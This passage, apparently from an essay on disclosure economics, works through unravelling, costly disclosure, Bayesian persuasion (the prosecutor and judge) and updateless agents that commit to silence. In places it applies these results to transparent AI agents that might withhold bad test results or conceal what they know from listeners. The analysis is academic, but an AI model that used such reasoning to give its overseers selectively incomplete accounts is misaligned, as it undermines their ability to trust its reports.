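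Multiplying out gives (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √q / (1 + √q).

If q = 0.25, the cut-off is 1/3. Out of every twelve sellers, three have no evidence, three hide evidence of a quality below 1/3, and six show theirs. The average quality is 1/2 among sellers without evidence and 1/6 among those hiding it, so buyers pay each silent seller 1/3.

Because the cut-off depends on the square root of q, even a small chance that a seller lacks evidence allows a lot of concealment. If only one seller in a hundred lacks evidence, the cut-off is 1/11, so about 9% of the sellers who have evidence still hide it. Unravelling becomes complete only as q approaches zero.

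Buyers in this example know the sellers' policy perfectly, but they can't see whether a particular silent seller has anything to hide, just as Cepheus's opponents can't see its cards. Similarly, a transparent agent's code may show that it withholds bad test results, but not whether there was a test.

The average price is still 1/2, so concealment only moves money between types of seller. Sellers who hide evidence get 1/6 more on average than their products are worth, at the expense of sellers who have no evidence to show.

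### When showing is costly

Some evidence is hard to produce or explain. Grossman mentions a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers would matter a great deal to a patient choosing between two doctors. To explain it in detail, the doctor might have to teach the patient four years of medicine. A simpler claim, such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", is too vague for anyone to check.

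Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) analysed disclosure that has a cost. Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that every seller has evidence, and that showing it costs c. If sellers below a cut-off t stay silent, buyers pay a silent seller t/2, the average quality of that group. A seller at the cut-off does equally well by showing the evidence, which brings t − c, or by staying silent, which brings t/2, so t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, sellers whose quality is below 0.2 stay silent and get 0.1. If the cost is 0.5 or more, no seller shows evidence.

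Silence is still bad news here, but it isn't the worst possible news, and buyers don't hold it against a seller as much as they would if showing were free. The larger change is ex ante:

| Policy, with a cost of 0.1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Everyone shows the evidence | 0.40 |
| Only qualities above 0.2 show it | 0.42 |
| Nobody shows it | 0.50 |

Full candour is the worst of the three policies, even though buyers foresee each one perfectly. Before learning its product's quality, a seller would prefer to commit to silence. Without that commitment, a seller who finds that the quality is 1 would rather pay 0.1 to show it and get 0.9 than stay silent and get 0.5. Sellers with good products therefore disclose to stand out, but the cost of doing so lowers sellers' average profit. This assumes that buyers use the evidence only to set the price. If it also helped them use the product better,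 they might pay enough extra to cover the cost of disclosure.

### Evidence that gives away too much

Agents may also hide evidence when showing it takes no resources and everyone knows it exists. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite Martini (2018) for this point. Their own example, discussed in "Disclosing only to those who disclose in return", is a country that can't let inspectors see how strong its army is without also revealing a weak point. In such cases, a single piece of evidence contains both good news and something the listener could exploit.

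In a commercial version, a firm wants to sell a stake to an investor who also owns a rival business. The firm's accounts would prove its profits, but they would also show which of its two main customers is unhappy. The rival would gain by courting the unhappy customer and lose money by courting the other. Without the accounts, it can't tell them apart, so it courts neither. Suppose the firm's value is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the investor pays the expected value, and losing the customer would cost the firm 0.1. Firms worth less than 0.2 then withhold their accounts, just as they would if showing them cost 0.1.

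Hagenbach and colleagues' conditions help explain why scepticism can't make firms disclose these accounts. Take two firms that are equally profitable but have different unhappy customers. Each would like to pass for the other, because the rival would then waste its effort on the wrong customer. Since each wants to pass for the other, neither is a worst-case type that a sceptic could infer from a refusal to show the accounts. The investor can assume the lowest possible profits, but it can't assume anything about the customers that would make both firms regret staying silent.

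Whether an inspector would help depends on why the evidence is hidden. If an inspector can check whether each of Dye's sellers has a test report, without reading it, sellers without one can prove it, and with q = 0.25 they get 1/2 instead of 1/3. Sellers with a report can no longer pass as sellers without one, so their silence unravels. This happens even if inspection is voluntary, as long as it is free, because every seller without a report would choose to be inspected, and buyers would infer that a seller who refuses has one.

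The same inspector would not help the investor, who never doubted that the firm had accounts. An inspector who read them in full and passed everything on would expose the unhappy customer, so a firm with modest profits would still refuse. But an accountant whom both sides trust could certify the profits and leave out the customers. Silence about profits would then unravel in the usual way, and the investor would learn everything it needed to set a fair price. The firm would still conceal its customers, so this is not full candour, but it is better for the firm than opening the accounts, and the investor loses only the chance to take a customer. Another option is to prevent the investor from using what it learns, which is the subject of "Truthful reports to a listener who is bound".

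### Listeners who are not sceptical enough

The remaining assumption is about what people infer from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested it in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game in which a sender has private information and chooses whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acts. They also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they themselves believed.

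Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling started but didn't finish. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they said they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. This is evidence against the explanation that senders misjudged their audience. Receivers also acted in line with their own beliefs, but many judged withheld information too generously. Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers didn't get repeated feedback.

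The four qualities from the start of this section show how generous buyers stop the process partway. Suppose that 80% of buyers ignore silence and pay 2.5 for it, while the other 20% work out correctly which sellers stay silent. Sellers of quality 3 and 4 still show their evidence, because nobody pays more than 2.5 for silence. Sellers of quality 1 and 2 stay silent. The sceptical buyers pay them 1.5, so the average price for silence is

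0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.3.

This is more than a seller of quality 2 would get by being candid. Such a seller does better by staying silent whenever more than two thirds of buyers are naive, even if the sceptical buyers assume the worst.

Here sellers also gain from concealment ex ante. Averaged over the four qualities, they get 2.9, compared with 2.5 under full candour. The extra 0.4 comes entirely from naive buyers, who pay 2.5 for products worth 1.5 on average. These buyers might have read the sellers' policy, but they haven't foreseen it in the sense that premise 1 requires, because a published rule about when a seller stays silent protects only buyers who work out what silence means under that rule.

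Other experiments suggest that this mistake is common. Fréchette and colleagues report that, in experiments with verifiable information, senders typically convey less than the theory predicts. In experiments with cheap talk, senders often convey more than predicted, and receivers tend to be too trusting. People seem too ready to believe claims that nobody can check, and not suspicious enough when someone withholds evidence.

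Unravelling has also failed outside the laboratory. Fréchette and colleagues cite studies of nutrition labels on food (Mathios, 2000) and hygiene grade cards in restaurants (Jin and Leslie, 2003). Field evidence is harder to interpret. A food company might leave off a label because its customers don't think about what a missing label means, because testing and printing cost money, or because customers can't tell whether it has tested the product. If customers were more sceptical, only the first reason would disappear.

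## Choosing a disclosure rule in advance

Most sellers in the last section decided what to show after learning their product's quality. An agent whose policy others can foresee may instead be able to choose its disclosure rule beforehand and let listeners interpret each message in light of that rule. This matters for premise 4 of the argument for full candour, that an agent gains nothing by concealment once listeners discount what it says. The premise held for the students, who could expect a wage of 50 under every policy, but it fails in many other cases because a listener can discount a message correctly and still act in a way that rewards the speaker for revealing only part of the truth.

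### Talk that binds nobody

A speaker who can't commit to a disclosure rule may achieve little, as cheap talk shows. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, the speaker wants an action 1/20 above the true value and can convey only which of three ranges contains that value. Suppose each side loses the square of the distance between the action and the one it wants. When the true value is 2/15, the boundary between the lowest and middle ranges, the speaker wants the action 11/60. The listener responds to each report with the midpoint of its range, which is 4/60 for the lowest and 18/60 for the middle. These are equally far from 11/60, so the speaker is indifferent between the two reports. If one report were better, speakers with values just across the boundary would switch to it, and the reports would no longer match the ranges.

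In this example, each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the speaker's bias, so fewer ranges fit as the bias grows. With a bias of 1/10, the speaker can use only two, divided at 0.3, and with a bias of 1/4 or more it can't convey anything.

Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges if they compare equilibria before the speaker learns the value. In the example, both would prefer full candour even to that equilibrium.

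| Policy, with a bias of 1/20 | Speaker's average loss | Listener's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.0858 | 0.0833 |
| Three ranges | 0.0184 | 0.0159 |
| Full candour | 0.0025 | 0 |

The speaker can't reach the last row with cheap talk. If the listener believed exact figures, the speaker would add 1/20 to each, and the listener would learn to expect this. A speaker that could visibly commit to reporting the exact value would do so and lose much less. Full candour is therefore the better rule to commit to in this case, and concealment would benefit the speaker only under a different kind of conflict.

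### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if guilt is more likely than innocence. At even odds she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

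A prosecutor who can only talk, and whom nothing binds, will say "guilty" every time. The judge learns nothing and acquits everyone, just as she would if he stayed silent. If he could bind himself to full candour, she would convict the guilty 30%. But his best rule is to say "guilty" whenever the defendant is guilty and also in 3/7 of the cases where the defendant is innocent. In 100 cases, this gives:

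| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor says "guilty" | 30 | 30 |
| Prosecutor says "innocent" | 0 | 40 |

When the judge hears "guilty", the probability of guilt is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 1/2,

which is just enough for a conviction. She convicts 60 people out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the rule to get as many convictions as possible.

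The judge makes no mistake in her reasoning. She puts the probability of guilt at 1/2 in 60 cases and zero in 40, which averages to 0.3, the true share of guilty defendants, so the prosecutor hasn't misled her on average. She also wouldn't do better by ignoring him. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases, and she is also right in 70 when she follows his reports (30 guilty and 40 innocent). If he told her everything he knew, she would be right in all 100. His reports give her information, but he gets all the benefit, and 30 innocent people are convicted.

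He can't get more than 60 convictions. If he said "guilty" in half of the innocent cases, 35 of his 65 accusations would be false, and the judge would stop convicting anyone. If he said it in 2/7 of them, he would get only 50 convictions.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of this rule are quite general. First, the listener takes the speaker's least preferred action only when she is certain that it is right, so the judge never acquits a guilty defendant. Second, a message that doesn't make her certain of the facts leaves her indifferent between two actions, because the speaker would gain nothing by making her more confident.

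The rule is fragile because it leaves these cases on the border between conviction and acquittal. If the judge had even a little evidence of her own, she would acquit in some of them, and a prosecutor who expected this would have to choose a different rule. The prosecutor would also be more honest with a stricter judge. If she convicted only when she was at least 90% sure, his best rule would be to accuse one in every 21 innocent defendants. He would then get about 33 convictions in 100 cases, only three more than under full candour.

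### How the method works in general

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method reduces the choice of a rule to a drawing:

1. For each belief the listener might hold, work out what she would do and what that is worth to the speaker. Plot the speaker's payoff against the belief.
2. Each rule leads the listener to various beliefs, depending on the message, and these must average out to the belief she started with. This is the only restriction, since for any set of beliefs with the right average there is a rule that produces it.
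3. The speaker can therefore reach any point on a straight line between two points of the curve, by sometimes inducing one belief and sometimes the other. The best payoff available is the height of the concave envelope, which is the lowest curve that never dips below the payoff curve and never bends upwards.

The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Its concave envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 1/2, then stays flat. At the starting belief of 0.3, the envelope equals 0.6, which is the share of cases that end in conviction under the best rule. That rule must produce the beliefs at the two ends of the sloping line, 0 and 1/2.

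If the payoff curve is strictly convex (it bends upwards everywhere), the speaker does best with full disclosure, which spreads the listener's beliefs as far apart as possible. If it is strictly concave (it bends downwards everywhere), the speaker does best to disclose nothing, which leaves the listener's belief unchanged. If it is a straight line, every rule gives the same average payoff.

The students' wage of 100p, where p is the probability that the student had passed, was a straight line. With half of all students passing, other ways of paying give different averages:

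| What the employer pays | Full candour | One failure in four claims a pass | Everyone stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100p | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100p² | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| 100√p | 50 | 56 | 71 |
| 100 if p is at least 4/5, otherwise 0 | 50 | 62.5 | 0 |

The employer in the last row hires only students who have probably passed, and pays them all the same. With this employer, the best rule lets one in four failing students claim a pass. This raises the share of students who get the job from 50% to 62.5%, but if any more failing students claimed a pass, the employer would hire no one. Accusing 3/7 of innocent defendants is best for the prosecutor for the same reason.

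The curve that matters is the speaker's payoff, which can differ from the money. A student who dislikes risk may care more about the first 50 than about the next 50. Such a student would prefer a rule of silence even if the employer paid 100p, because silence guarantees 50, while candour brings either 100 or nothing.

Premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 2, because the listener's actions don't have to average out as her beliefs do. When she has only a few options, she typically takes the same action over a range of beliefs, then switches to another. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if she has finitely many options and isn't exactly undecided at the start, a speaker does better with some disclosure than with none whenever there is any news it would want to share. If there are only two options and the speaker always wants the same one, it does better still by disclosing just enough to make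 her choose it.

They apply this to firms that let customers try a product. Suppose the value of a car to a buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer could get 0.6 by spending the money elsewhere. Without a test drive, nobody buys, since the average value is only 0.5. If a test drive revealed everything, 40% would buy. The dealer does best with a shorter test drive that shows only whether the value is above 0.2. The average value above that point is 0.6, so 80% buy. Half of these buyers would have turned the car down after a full test drive.

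This works because the dealer is frank with the other 20%. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a salesman who openly tells some buyers that a car isn't for them gains credibility with the rest, who will then pay more.

### Where the commitment comes from

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor doesn't know who is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the United States Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. A prosecutor who wants convictions would volunteer evidence against the accused anyway.

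Such a prosecutor discloses everything he knows, so he practises full candour as defined so far. He gets his 60 convictions by choosing not to find out more. The same calculation applies to a speaker who can't help knowing the truth but can commit to a rule for reporting it, possibly a random one. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention a school that adopts a coarse grading scale and an agency that chooses how to score hospitals, which, unlike the prosecutor, conceal what they know. A transparent agent whose code contains its disclosure rule is in the same position as the school, provided the code determines what it says.

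Other commitments hold because they are public. Major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if its design was registered before anyone enrolled, so researchers can't quietly change the design when the results disappoint. A soft-drink maker that holds a public taste test lets customers see the test and the result. Contracts and reputations can also hold an organisation to a fixed way of gathering information.

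An agent commits to a disclosure rule only if the listener would interpret its messages differently under a different rule. Being predictable isn't enough for this. Crawford and Sobel's listener also knows the speaker's policy, since in equilibrium she correctly expects the three ranges. But she would interpret the reports the same way if the speaker secretly changed its policy, so the speaker is tempted to exaggerate. A good predictor meets the requirement if she responds to the rule the agent will actually follow, and so does a listener who reads the agent's code. In both cases, the agent must still follow the rule after learning the facts, which is the subject of "Keeping to the rule after learning the secret".

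Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker who can commit to a disclosure rule in advance does at least as well as it would in any other communication game with the same payoffs, because it could commit to whatever rule it would follow in that game.

Evidence can sometimes replace commitment. Suppose the prosecutor chooses the investigation publicly but sees the result privately, and can withhold it but not fake it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes are the same as if he had to report everything, because the judge knows that a result exists and will assume the worst if he withholds it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) extends this to a sender who chooses strategically which results to disclose. The listener allows for the selection, but the sender can still bring about the beliefs it would have chosen with full commitment. This requires silence to lead to the action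 the sender likes least. It can sometimes work even if there is a chance that the sender was unable to run any experiment, which would give a silent sender an excuse.

### When interests move closer

Crawford and Sobel found that under cheap talk, a speaker generally discloses more as its interests come closer to the listener's. When the speaker commits to a disclosure rule in advance, the effect depends on how the interests come closer.

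Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician. The politician wants the policy that is best for society, and the lobbyist wants a compromise between that policy and an extreme one favoured by the lobbyist's interest group. The lobbyist should commission a study that reveals everything if the socially best policy has more than half the weight in the compromise, and no study if it has less than half.

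Suppose the best policy is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the interest group favours 2, and each side loses the square of its distance from the policy it wants. With α = 0.8, the lobbyist wants 0.4 if the best policy is 0 and 1.2 if it is 1. The lobbyist's average loss is 0.10 with a full study and 0.25 with no study. With α = 0.2, the lobbyist wants 1.6 or 1.8, and the average loss is 1.60 with a full study and 1.45 with no study.

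The choice depends on whether the lobbyist wants the policy to respond to the facts, not on how extreme the interest group is. If the group favoured 10 instead of 2, the lobbyist would lose far more, but the extra loss would be the same with or without the study. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the lobbyist never commissions a slanted study in this model, whereas industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. To explain the difference, they suggest that real audiences may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that the payoffs may differ from those in the model.

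The prosecutor example shows that closer interests can reduce disclosure. Suppose the judge moves closer to the prosecutor's interests and convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 40%. Because she is now easier to persuade, he tells her less. He accuses 45 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30, and gets 75 convictions.

Now suppose the prosecutor's interests move closer to the judge's. He still gets 1 for each conviction, but he also gets w whenever the verdict is just. Convicting an innocent defendant is therefore worth 1 to him, and acquitting one is worth w. He keeps his old rule while w is below 1 and switches to full disclosure once it is above 1. In this example, bringing their interests closer never reduces disclosure, though it may have no effect until they are quite close.

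Curello and Sinander (2024), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, work out when changes of the second kind lead to more disclosure in general. They assume that the speaker's payoff depends only on the average value the listener expects. They call the new payoff curve "coarsely more convex" than the old one if it passes a test for every pair of expectations between which the old curve never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints. For each such pair, the new curve must also never rise above its own line, and must be strictly below it wherever the old curve was strictly below its line. When a curve stays on or below its line, the speaker does at least as well by spreading the listener's expectations out to the two endpoints. Curello and Sinander prove that these are exactly the changes that never lead the speaker to choose a strictly less informative rule, whatever the listener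 believed at the start.

The new rule might still reveal something that the old one hid and hide something that the old one revealed, so this doesn't quite guarantee more disclosure. If there are only two possible states, such as guilty and innocent, a coarsely more convex payoff always leads to at least as much disclosure. With more states, the guarantee holds only if the original payoff curve has a property called the crater property, which requires any valley in the curve to be wide, shallow and steep-sided. The paper describes this as demanding, though it holds for the S-shaped curves common in applications.

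Adding a fixed share of the listener's payoff to the speaker's own, as with w above, always makes the curve coarsely more convex. But a speaker can also care about the listener in a way that favours silence. In Curello and Sinander's example, the speaker gives more weight to the listener's welfare when it is low than when it is high. A doctor who feels this way about a patient may decide that the harm of bad news outweighs the benefit of good news, and so may withhold a result that a more selfish doctor might have disclosed.

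### Rules that might not hold

Real commitments are often unreliable, and the model in the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues allows for this. The sender announces a rule, then learns the facts and may secretly revise the rule for those facts. The message follows the announced rule with probability ρ and the revision otherwise. The receiver sees the announced rule and the message, but not the revision. When ρ = 0, the model is cheap talk if messages are unverifiable and a disclosure game like Grossman's if they are verifiable. When ρ = 1 and messages are unverifiable, it is Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

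In the laboratory version, an urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer draws one. The receiver wins $2 for guessing its colour correctly. The sender wins $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's colour.

Suppose messages are unverifiable and that, of 30 balls drawn, ten are red and 20 are blue. The sender would like to say "red" for all ten red balls and ten of the blue ones, which is the most false reports it can make with the receiver still willing to believe "red". But a sender who gets to revise will always say "red". If ρ = 0.8, revisions produce four false reports on average, so the announced rule can allow only six more among the other 16 blue balls. The sender therefore announces a more honest rule than it would need with full commitment, to offset the lies it will tell if it can revise. If ρ is below 1/2, revisions alone produce more than ten false reports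 on average, and the receiver ignores the message whatever rule the sender announces.

When messages are verifiable, the sender can prove the ball's colour or say nothing. With full commitment, the best rule is to stay silent about the ten red balls and ten of the blue ones, and to prove that the other ten are blue. Silence then raises the probability of red from 1/3 to 1/2, so it is good news, contrary to premise 3.

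The chance to revise undermines this rule too. A sender who can revise will prove the ball is red if it is, and stay silent if it is blue. If ρ is below 2/3, so many silent senders have blue balls that the receiver guesses blue after silence. Every sender with a red ball then prefers to prove it, and the receiver always learns the color. More commitment therefore makes communication more informative when messages are unverifiable, but less informative when they are verifiable.

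Fréchette and colleagues ran six treatments, pairing each of the two kinds of message with ρ = 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The 384 participants, all New York University undergraduates, each played 25 rounds in a fixed role, with a new partner drawn at random every round. Informativeness here is the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a receiver using Bayes's rule would make. It is 0 if the sender conveys nothing useful and 1 if the sender conveys everything. The observed figures are averages over the last ten rounds.

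| Messages | | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable | Predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Both effects go in the direction the theory predicts, and senders understood part of the problem. In the unverifiable treatment with ρ = 0.8, the rules they announced had an informativeness of 0.43 and their revisions only 0.02. In the verifiable treatment, the revisions were more informative than the announced rules, at 0.99 compared with 0.83. Receivers also gave much more attention to the announced rule when it was binding than when the sender could probably revise it.

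The sizes of the effects fit the predictions less well. With verifiable messages, moving from ρ = 0.2 to full commitment reduced informativeness by only about a quarter of the predicted amount. In theory, verifiability shouldn't matter under full commitment, but senders conveyed more than twice as much information when messages were verifiable.

Fréchette and colleagues attribute most of this gap to "commitment blindness". A commitment-blind sender announces the rule that would be best if the sender could not be bound by it. When messages are unverifiable, this sender always says "red", which nobody believes. When they are verifiable, the sender proves the ball is red whenever it is, so the receiver can always work out the colour. When the researchers grouped the strategies for ρ = 0.8, 30% fitted this description in the unverifiable treatment and 33% in the verifiable one. Only 46% and 23%,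 respectively, were close to the predicted equilibrium.

An aversion to lying explains the results less well, because it would have made senders more informative when messages were unverifiable, but they were less informative than predicted. A statistical model that combined these groups of strategies with random mistakes reproduced 70 to 80% of the gap. But because the groups came from the same data, this fit doesn't show that the explanation would predict behaviour elsewhere.

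The task may also just have been hard, since choosing probabilities for several messages in each state is unfamiliar. Fréchette and colleagues cite an experiment in which Nguyen (2017) gave senders a simpler interface with a small menu of ready-made rules. A large fraction of the senders chose optimally, given how receivers behaved, and their choices involved partial disclosure.

Many receivers in the experiment didn't use Bayes's rule, and they were less willing to guess red at even odds than the theory assumes. Against these receivers, a sender with full commitment would have earned the most by revealing more than predicted, with an informativeness of about 0.60 for unverifiable messages and 0.75 for verifiable ones. Some concealment would still have earned more than full candour, and full candour more than saying nothing useful. The case for partial disclosure therefore holds even if the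 listener reasons imperfectly, as long as she responds more strongly to better evidence.

### Who gets to go first

*Information Bargaining* (2025), which tests persuasion games on language models, argues that the sender's advantage comes partly from private information and partly from proposing a rule first, so that the receiver can only respond. The study first checked five models against published theory in 62 of its 87 settings and kept the two that agreed well enough, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. With these models, the results for persuasion and bargaining over many rounds were consistent with each other, as the argument predicts.

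This is weak evidence about how language models behave in general, because the study selected models for agreeing with the theory and three of the five failed the test. Prompts can also build in the theory. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the prompt for a Bayesian receiver tells the model to update by Bayes's rule and always choose the action with the highest expected utility. A model that follows this prompt can show what the theory implies in a given setting, but not whether people or other models would behave that way.

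The point about going first also holds in the courtroom, without these tests. Suppose the judge could bind herself, before the prosecutor chose his rule, to acquit anyone whose guilt wasn't certain. If his rule then said "guilty" about even a few innocent defendants, she would acquit everyone, so his best rule would be to tell the truth in every case, with 30 convictions in 100 cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that when both sides can commit fully and there is an outcome the speaker likes least in every case, full disclosure is always an equilibrium. But the judge would have to keep her word and acquit even when a report left her 90% sure of guilt and she would rather convict.

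## Keeping to the rule after learning the secret

An agent that chooses a disclosure rule before learning the facts may find the rule hard to keep once it learns them, because the rule that looked best beforehand may be bad for the type the agent turns out to be. Similarly, a judge who commits to acquitting in doubtful cases must later acquit people she would rather convict.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be good or bad. It will learn which, and can then prove it. If the listener thinks the agent is good with probability p, the agent's payoff is √p, whether or not it offers proof.

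| Policy | Ex ante | Interim, good | Interim, bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence whatever the facts | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Full candour | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The payoff curve bends downwards, so silence is the best rule to choose in advance. But an agent that learns it is good can get 1 by showing its proof. Unless something holds it to the rule, it will show the proof, silence will then reveal that an agent is bad, and the average payoff will be 0.5.

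Silence is the better rule in advance, whatever the odds. If the agent is good with probability g, silence yields √g and candour yields g on average, and √g is larger for any g between 0 and 1. The good type gives up less by staying silent when good agents are more common, losing 0.293 at even odds but only 0.1 if 81% of agents are good.

### Silence as insurance

The square root can represent a dislike of risk. When both types stay silent, the good type accepts less than it could get and the bad type gets more, just as people whose houses don't burn down pay for those whose houses do. Nobody can buy this insurance once everyone knows which houses will burn.

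Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, made this point about markets. He imagines people who own claims to future corn, each of which pays out in only one state of the world. If someone announces the true state before they have traded, some become richer and others poorer, and they can no longer share that risk. He concludes that if there is trade but no production, people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

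For example, suppose one farmer will harvest 100 bushels in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and another farmer will harvest the reverse. Both kinds of year are equally likely, and each farmer values a harvest at the square root of the number of bushels. If they agree to share before they know the weather, each gets 50 bushels, worth 7.07. If a forecaster announces the weather before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer then has an even chance of 100 bushels or none, which is worth 5 on average, the same as 25 bushels for certain. Each would therefore give up to 25 of his 50 bushels to keep the forecaster quiet.

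These are the agent's payoffs multiplied by ten. Hirshleifer wrote about public announcements, so applying his argument to an agent with evidence about itself is an extension, but the reasoning is the same. Timing also matters, because the announcement would do no harm if the farmers had already agreed to share.

Early disclosure can also be useful. Hirshleifer notes that it may improve decisions about what to produce, but that this gain must be weighed against the added risk. *The Two Faces of Information* argues that public information weakens market insurance but helps people insure themselves by reacting to bad news. If an early warning let the unlucky farmer earn 18 bushels by working elsewhere, both farmers would prefer the announcement. Similarly, a worker who hides an illness may keep a healthy worker's wage but won't get lighter duties.

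### Who decides, and when

Unravelling requires each type to decide for itself. The good type compares 1 with 0.707 and ignores how its choice affects the bad type, as though the bad type were a different agent.

Sometimes the types are different people. If students hold their own certificates, those who passed will show them. With a square-root payoff, a school that controls all the results and cares about its students' average payoff would withhold them. A program's author is in the same position as the school. If she writes the program before anyone knows the facts, and nobody can change it afterwards, she writes it to disclose nothing, because the average payoff is 0.707 with silence and 0.5 with disclosure.

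An updateless agent can do this without a school or an author, because it keeps to the policy of silence even after learning that it is good. Writers on updateless decision theory discuss a card game with this structure. A player gets a high or low card and may show it, then loses p² dollars, where p is the opponent's probability that the card is high. A player who never shows a card loses 25 cents every time. Showing a low card would save that 25 cents, but if the opponent knows that the player shows low cards, hiding a high card reveals it, and the player loses a dollar. A player who shows only low cards therefore loses 50 cents on average.

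This is a problem for the argument for full candour, which relies on others foreseeing the agent's policy, because predictability can also make an agent less candid. Here the agent can stay silent without seeming to admit anything, because the listener foresees that it would have stayed silent in either case. If the listener took it for an ordinary agent, silence would look like an admission, and the agent would do better to be candid.

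An updateless agent has no general preference for secrecy. If the payoff curve bent upwards instead, the agent would choose in advance to be candid.

### Choosing the rule with the secret in hand

Suppose an agent can sign a binding pledge of silence, but only after learning its type. A bad agent would sign, while a good one would rather show its proof, so a listener who sees the agent sign can conclude that it is bad. The pledge works only if the agent signed before it knew its type and the listener can tell that it did.

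*Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) studies a more general form of this problem. A principal is someone who sets the rules under which others act, such as an employer who designs a contract. To conceal private information, the principal has to choose rules in a way that doesn't depend on it, but the information may affect which rules the principal prefers. Myerson calls a choice that reveals nothing about the information "inscrutable", and develops a theory of which rules a principal could choose in this way.

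Koessler and Skreta (2022), in *Informed Information Design*, apply the idea to Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. Their prosecutor already knows whether the defendant is guilty when he chooses a disclosure rule, though he can't interfere with the rule once he has chosen it. He wants long sentences. The judge acquits if the probability of guilt is below 1/3, gives 20 years in prison if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and gives 30 years if it is 2/3 or higher.

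Suppose 10 of 60 defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who chose a rule before learning who was guilty would accuse all 10 and 20 innocent people. A third of the accused would be guilty, and each would be sentenced to two decades. But a prosecutor who knows that a defendant is guilty would rather prove it and get a sentence of three decades. Koessler and Skreta look for rules that the prosecutor would still follow after learning whether the defendant is guilty. The best of these accuses all 10 guilty people and only 5 innocent ones. The prosecutor's payoffs, in decades per defendant, are as follows.

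| Rule | Defendant is guilty | Defendant is innocent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in advance | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Best that withstands the temptation | 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Full candour | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

Learning the secret before choosing the rule lowers the prosecutor's average payoff by a quarter, but he still conceals something. If the judge could only acquit or give a 20-year sentence, the prosecutor would lose nothing, because the best rule to choose before learning the secret would already get him the longest possible sentence for every guilty defendant.

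The first rule in the table can still technically be an equilibrium, because the judge might respond to any other rule by becoming so sure of the defendant's innocence that no evidence could change her mind. Koessler and Skreta find it unreasonable that a prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty should settle for less because of such a belief. They require the judge's response to be credible, meaning that when she sees an unexpected rule, she attributes it only to types of prosecutor who would gain from it. A rule that passes this test must give every type at least as much as full candour would.

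In the square-root example, full disclosure is the only rule the agent would keep to after learning the secret. The good type must get a payoff of 1, so whenever the agent is good, the listener has to be certain of it, and this also reveals the bad type.

The good type is tempted because it has proof. Koessler and Skreta (2026), in *Informed communication equilibrium*, consider principals who can't prove what they know and who choose a communication device, such as a mediator, after learning it. Listeners can respond to an unexpected device by ignoring its messages. An outcome therefore survives if, for some belief listeners might form on seeing the device, every type does at least as well as in some equilibrium without communication under that belief. But in one example with several listeners, the device that was best before the principal learned the secret doesn't survive.

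In the square-root example, the agent does keep to silence if it has no proof, since a bad agent could also say "I'm good". An agent that expects to benefit from silence might therefore do well not to collect proof.

An updateless agent seems to avoid Myerson's dilemma even if it has proof and chooses its rule after learning its type, because its choice doesn't depend on its type. It could sign the pledge of silence after learning that it was good, and a listener who knew it was updateless would learn nothing from the signature. This is an inference from Myerson's condition, since his theory is about principals who want what is best for the type they turned out to be.

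### A bargain the good type never made

The good agent might object that it never agreed to insure anyone. The traveller who pays at the cash machine got a ride in return, whereas the good agent, by staying silent, gives up 0.293 to help a bad agent that it might have been but isn't.

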